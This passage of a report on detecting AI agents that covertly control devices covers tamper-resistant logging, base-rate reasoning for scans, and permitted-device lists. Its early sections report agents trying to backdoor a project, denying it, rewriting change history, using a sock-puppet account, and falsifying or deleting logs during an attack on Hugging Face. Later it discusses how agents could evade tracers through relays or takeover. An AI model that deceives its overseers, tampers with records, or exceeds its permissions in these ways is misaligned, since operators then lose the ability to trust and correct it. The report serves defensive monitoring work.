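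An agent in a separate test did rewrite a record. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute evaluation in which an agent spent 34 hours trying to add malicious code to someone else's project. When a bystander warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and rewrote the history of its proposed change to remove the evidence. It also used a second account to vouch for its own work. The maintainer still rejected the change.

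The institute had switched off the model provider's cyber safeguards for the test. It found 19 unauthorised actions on the internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. The case shows why an investigator shouldn't rely on a Git history that the agent can overwrite.

### Using a model to analyse the evidence

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR's team gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and the rest had used an unreleased research model.

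The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that the team sometimes noticed only much later. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a graph. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to accept the attacking agents' view of events. When it summarised a case where an agent had submitted a malicious code change under a harmless description, it didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

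METR found no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but says it might have missed one. The analysis may therefore make the agents seem less deceptive or better organised than they were. METR also says it could not have done the investigation in six days without such help.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first sent its logs to commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own computers, which also kept stolen passwords and keys from leaving the company.

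GLM-5.2 turned out not to be one of the attacking models, but when Hugging Face published its disclosure, it didn't know which model the attackers had used and thought it might have been a downloadable one. An operator who suspects its own agent of controlling a device usually does know which model the agent uses, so it can choose a different one for the analysis. That model can still make mistakes, so people need to check the main findings against the original records.

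### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is Hugging Face's forensic account. The summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which investigators grouped into about 6,280 clusters. Most of the actions failed (Fortune, 2026), so an investigator who counted only successful commands would have missed most of the evidence of what the agents were trying to do.

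The agents had used a sandbox at another company as a base, and the investigators recovered some of the agents' logs from it. The agents had administrator rights there, so they could have altered these logs. Hugging Face matched the actions to records from its own servers, which supports the account much better than the sandbox logs alone. The total includes only the actions that the investigators could recover, so the real number may be higher.

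Even this detailed record didn't settle why the agents attacked. Hugging Face concluded that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could also read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Similarly, a complete list of commands could show that an agent had closed a valve, but not whether it meant to stop a leak or cause damage.

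Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how outside researchers reassembled over 80,000 payloads from public web links that the agents had created during the attack but no longer controlled. The researchers report that the agents tried to delete evidence of their work, but the links stayed online for more than two months.

Hugging Face confirmed that these payloads matched its own findings, although it hadn't known about this set of links. The researchers found the links partly by luck, while investigating something else. An operator can't count on an agent using a public service that keeps copies.

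### Warning signs before the response

OpenAI had several warnings before it recognised the attack on Hugging Face. Its report gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported a scan of its internal research network | Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and found the agents' message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop |
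| 5 July | After the package server failed, staff found an unauthorised user and signs of administrator access | OpenAI took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses |
| 19 July | Suspicious activity on its internal systems | OpenAI connected it to the Hugging Face attack the next day and began containment |

OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents set up a new message board the next day. The attack on Hugging Face took place mainly between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected it from its own security records and disclosed it on 16 July. Three days later, OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity that led it to the cause.

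In late May, an internal team at OpenAI had also seen an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission. The managers responsible for incident response didn't understand the importance of the agents' communication, even after the server failed in July. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Staff had the June alert and had traced it to the right test, so better recording alone would not have fixed the problem. An operator who traces device connections also has to decide in advance who will read the alerts and who can stop the agent. If an agent unexpectedly connects to a pump controller, for example, the person on call should be able to cut the connection without first proving that the agent meant harm.

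### Keeping the records out of the agent's reach

The main rule in designing a recording system is to both collect and store records where the agent can't write. OpenAI's transcripts show why safe storage isn't enough. Some contained false entries from the start because the agents had interfered with the software that ran their commands.

The agent should run without administrator rights in a container or virtual machine, with the tracer outside it. The tracer should send each event immediately to a separate log server, where the sending computer can add entries but not change or delete them. Neither the agent nor its tools should have a login for that server. At OpenAI, many agents shared one credential for the package server, and some used it to gain administrator access.

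The events should also carry consecutive numbers, and the tracer should send a regular signal even when nothing is happening. If event 4,012 follows event 3,950, or the signal stops, the operator knows that something is missing. The cause could still be a crash or a network fault.

An agent that takes over the whole computer can stop the tracer or make it send false events. The log server would still have the events from before the takeover, which might include the takeover itself. For later events, the operator needs another source, such as a broker's log or a network capture made outside the sandbox, as in PLCBench.

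None of these studies tests the full arrangement against an agent that secretly controls a device. The greenhouse could use a fairly simple version. A small computer between the agent's machine and the heater's controller would copy every Modbus message to its own disk, and the agent would have no account on that computer.

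## How much a finding, or a clean scan, should change the estimate

An investigator rarely has a full copy of every command, like the one the small computer in the greenhouse would keep. More often, they find a library in one workspace, a key in another and nothing in the rest. Bayes' rule shows how much each result should change the estimated chance that an agent is secretly controlling a device.

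### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Let H be the hypothesis that a workspace hides device control, and E the evidence, such as a library. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the rule in this form:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ [P(H) × P(E given H) + P(not H) × P(E given not H)]

P(H), the base rate, is the chance that a workspace hides device control, as estimated before anyone looks at the evidence. The top of the fraction is the chance that a workspace hides device control and has the trace. The bottom is that same chance plus the chance that a workspace is ordinary and has the trace.

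The rule is simpler in odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is P(E given H) divided by P(E given not H). When a scanner flags a device, this is the share of real cases it flags divided by the share of ordinary cases it flags. A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged, a higher ratio raises it, and a lower ratio reduces it.

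People often forget the base rate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people far outnumber the real cases.

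### A worked example with assumed numbers

The rates in this example are assumptions. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 workspaces, 10 of which contain hidden device control, and an MQTT library is in 90% of those 10 and 3% of the other 9,990.

A scan for the library would flag 9 of the hidden cases and about 300 ordinary workspaces, so only 9 of the 309 hits, or 2.9%, would be real. This share is low despite a fairly high likelihood ratio (90 ÷ 3 = 30) because the chance started at only 0.1%.

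Now suppose the investigator also looks for an unregistered device key, one missing from the operator's register of issued keys. Such a key is in 60% of the hidden cases and 0.2% of the rest, which gives a likelihood ratio of 300. For now, we treat the two traces as independent within each group, so workspaces with and without the library are equally likely to have such a key.

On average, 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 hidden cases and 300 × 0.002 = 0.6 ordinary workspaces would have both traces. About 90% of the workspaces with both traces (5.4 of 6) would therefore be hidden cases. Calculating with odds gives the same result, since 1/999 × 30 × 300 is about 9, or nine to one.

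If the agents write their own protocol code, the library might appear in only 10% of the hidden cases. The key would be as common as before, because the broker still requires it:

| Agents' code | What the scan requires | Workspaces flagged | Share that are real | Hidden cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a library | Library | 309 | 2.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Uses a library | Unregistered key | 26 | 23% | 4 of 10 |
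| Uses a library | Both | 6 | 90% | 4.6 of 10 |
| Self-written | Library | 301 | 0.3% | 9 of 10 |
| Self-written | Unregistered key | 26 | 23% | 4 of 10 |
| Self-written | Both | 1.2 | 50% | 9.4 of 10 |

Requiring both traces makes each alarm more trustworthy, but it misses almost half the hidden cases even when the agents use a library, and more than 9 of the 10 when they write their own code. An operator who expects agents to write their own code would do better to check all 26 workspaces that have an unregistered key, since 6 of them contain hidden device control.

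### How the starting estimate affects the result

The base rate of 10 in 10,000 is the least certain number in the example. If only 1 workspace in 10,000 hid device control, 47% of the joint hits would be real instead of 90%. If 100 in 10,000 did, 99% of the joint hits would be real.

An incident can raise the starting estimate, so a finding that is a poor reason for suspicion in a routine scan can be a useful lead after an incident. Suppose a pump has changed speed without explanation and an agent in one of ten workspaces must be responsible. If each workspace is equally likely, each has a 10% chance before the search. Finding the MQTT library in one of them raises its chance to 77%, compared with 2.9% in the routine scan.

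Continuous monitoring needs a much lower false-alarm rate than an occasional scan, because it makes many more checks. Axelsson imagined a small computer network that produced a million log entries a day, with two intrusions that each affected ten entries. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one harmless entry in 100,000, about a third of its alarms would be wrong. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless entries, about 98% would be wrong.

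The detection rate mattered much less than the false-alarm rate. When Axelsson lowered it from 100% to 70% and kept the lower false-alarm rate, the share of correct alarms fell only from 66% to 58%. His figures were also assumptions, but they suggest that an operator who logs every connection to a controller should try to reduce false alarms first.

Too many false alarms can also make people stop trusting a detector. Axelsson cites research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggests that most would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false. He found no such experiments on computer intrusions. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless, and proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond. An operator who received the 309 library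 alerts would probably stop reading them long before reaching the ninth real case.

### What a clean scan shows

A clean scan lowers the estimate much only if the scan would probably have found something on a device that an AI agent was secretly controlling. Suppose the estimate before the scan is 0.1%. If 90% of secretly controlled devices contain the library the scan looks for, a clean result lowers the estimate to about 0.01%. If only 10% contain it, the estimate stays near 0.09%.

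The investigator usually doesn't know which figure applies. If half the hidden cases involve self-written code, the library would be in 50% of them on average, and a clean scan would lower the chance to about 0.05%.

The difference matters more after an incident. Each of the ten workspaces that could have changed the pump's speed starts with a 10% chance of having done so. A clean library scan would lower a workspace's chance to about 1% if its agent was likely to use a library, but only to about 9% if the agent was likely to write its own code. In the second case, the investigator shouldn't rule the workspace out.

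A clean scan can look more reliable than it is because hidden device control is rare. In the example, 99.9% of workspaces are harmless, so a scanner that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.9% of them. Axelsson makes a related calculation and finds "no cause for concern", because when there is no alarm, there is almost always no intrusion. But this can be true even if the detector doesn't work. The investigator should judge a clean scan by how much it lowers the estimated chance of hidden control.

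### Why the indicators are rarely independent

Multiplying 30 by 300 was correct only because we assumed that the library and the key were independent. Otherwise, the second likelihood ratio has to take the first finding into account:

P(key given library and H) ÷ P(key given library and not H)

In ordinary workspaces, the two traces probably occur together, because an engineer who has a key for an MQTT broker is likely to have an MQTT library as well. Suppose all 20 of the ordinary workspaces with an unregistered key also have the library. About 25 workspaces would then have both traces, and only 5.4 of them, or 21%, would be real cases. Multiplying the two ratios would instead give 90%. Finding the library adds nothing here, because 23% of all workspaces with an unregistered key are real cases.

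Among the hidden cases, one choice can remove several traces together. If an agent moves its work to another host, the library, key, configuration file and script can all disappear from the workspace under investigation. Suppose each of these four traces is in 6 of the 10 hidden cases, and almost no ordinary workspace has any of them:

| How the traces go missing | Hidden cases with none of the four | Chance of hidden control after one clean scan | Chance after four clean scans |
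|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.26 of 10 | 0.04% | 0.003% |
| All together, in the 4 cases where the agent used another host | 4 of 10 | 0.04% | 0.04% |

In the first row, the chance that a hidden case lacks all four traces is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.026. In the second row, the first clean scan lowers the estimate from 0.1% to 0.04%, and the other three don't change it. An investigator who wrongly assumed the scans were independent would underestimate the remaining chance by a factor of about 16.

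Real cases probably fall between these two extremes. An agent that writes its own code can avoid leaving the library on the disk but still leave the key, while one that relays commands through another host can avoid leaving either. A record that the agent's choice of method wouldn't affect is therefore more useful than another scan of the same disk. For example, the device's broker could still log a connection from the other host. Two logs from the same tracer count as one piece of evidence, because an agent that takes over the tracer can falsify both.

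### Comparing the indicators

Entries marked "measured" rest on a published count or test. The others rest on reasoning, documentation or individual cases.

| Trace | Common innocent explanation | What can remove or hide it | Independent record that can help confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client library | Home automation, monitoring, or a ready-made container image (measured) | Self-written code | Original container image, broker's log |
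| Login, key or certificate | Placeholder passwords (measured), keys that came with an image (measured) | Encryption on the disk (measured), a relay | Register of issued keys, broker's log |
| Configuration file or register map | Simulators, approved monitoring | Working without a map (measured), a tool server elsewhere | Operator's equipment list, controller's log |
| Script that writes to a device | Approved automation, simulators | Obfuscation (measured on other kinds of code), code the agent never saves | Backup outside the agent's reach, network capture |
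| Self-written protocol code | Programs that pack bytes for images or GPS data | Obfuscation | Network capture |
| Unreadable file | Minified, compiled or commercially protected code | Readable code with misleading names | Published release, operator's own build |
| Agent's transcript of a command | A request that failed (measured for file changes) | False entries (measured) | System-call log stored elsewhere |
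| Logged connection to a controller | A script that only reads | A relay, administrator rights on the computer | Controller's or gateway's log |

The measured entries come from other settings, such as users' ChatGPT conversations and a benchmark whose agents had no reason to hide, so the figures they are based on can't replace the 3% or 0.2% in the worked example.

An operator could measure those two rates by scanning a random sample of workspaces that people have already checked by hand. If 30 of 1,000 harmless workspaces contained an MQTT library, the false-alarm rate would be about 3%. The estimate for unregistered keys would be much rougher. If the true rate were 0.2%, the operator would expect to find two workspaces with such keys, but could easily find none or four by chance.

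The detection rates of 90% and 60% are harder to measure, because the operator would need workspaces from which an agent is known to have secretly controlled a device. The operator could create these in a staged test where agents try to control a harmless device without being noticed. The results would apply only to the models and methods tested, so an agent that behaved differently could be much harder to find.

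### Lists of permitted devices, libraries and keys

An operator can reduce false alarms by listing in advance what each agent may use. For the greenhouse, an entry might permit one agent to use pymodbus and to write values from 150 to 220 (15 to 22 degrees) to register 10 of the heater's controller. The entry should also state who approved it and when it expires. The operator should keep the list where the agents can't edit it.

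If such lists account for 95% of the 300 ordinary workspaces with an MQTT library, the scan would flag about 15 of them along with the 9 hidden cases. The share of alarms that are real would rise from 2.9% to 37.5%, assuming that none of the 9 agents had permission to use the library.

The entries have to be specific to each workspace. If the operator permitted paho-mqtt everywhere, the scan would never flag the library and would miss all 9 cases.

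CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written jointly by nine agencies from seven countries, recommends parts of this approach. It advises operators to keep an inventory of AI components and the systems that rely on them, and to log the components' inputs and outputs. An operator would still need to add to the inventory which pumps or valves each agent may command.

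CISA also recommends logging an AI system under its own identity, separate from ordinary users and machines. This would help when an agent and its operator would otherwise share a broker login. For some AI systems, CISA suggests sending data out of the industrial network without giving the system lasting access to that network. If a plant followed this advice, any connection from the agent's computer to a controller would be unexpected, so an alarm about one would be more likely to be real.

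The guidance also advises operators to compare an AI system's false positives with the base rate of true positives. This advice concerns the accuracy of AI systems in general, but the same comparison applies to a scanner for hidden device control.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies, gives broader advice. It recommends that operators keep a trusted registry of agents, deny access to any agent or key that isn't in it, and regularly compare it with the agents that are actually running. It also recommends an approved list of tools and versions, logs that agents can't write to, and several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs.

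If the broker refused every unregistered key, an agent couldn't have used such a key found in its workspace to control a device through that broker after the rule took effect. The key could still be evidence that the agent had tried to, or that it had controlled the device earlier.

A list can also cause errors if nobody keeps it up to date. ASD's ACSC warns that incomplete or outdated lists may let agents use resources beyond their intended permissions. Engineers can also cause false alarms by installing new sensors and forgetting to register the keys. If this raised the share of ordinary workspaces with an unregistered key from 0.2% to 2%, only 47% of the joint hits in the original example would be real, even if the library and key were independent.

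A list of permitted items can't reveal an agent that misuses one of them. In a hypothetical example from ASD's ACSC, a purchasing agent has broad access to contracts and payments. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions.

The same could happen with a heater. Suppose that in 3 of the 9 hidden cases with an MQTT library, the agent is allowed to use the library for one device but secretly commands another through the same broker. A scan that ignores permitted libraries would miss all three, so it would find only 6 of the 10 hidden cases, and 29% of its alarms would be real instead of 37.5%. A list of permitted topics could catch these agents if the broker enforced it or logged every message.

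An agent might also misuse the device it has permission to control. Limits on values would stop the greenhouse agent from setting the heater to 40 degrees, but not from switching it between 15 and 22 every few minutes, which could waste fuel and wear out the equipment. Each command would use a permitted library, key, register and value, so to notice the problem, someone would have to compare the whole sequence of commands with the operator's instructions.
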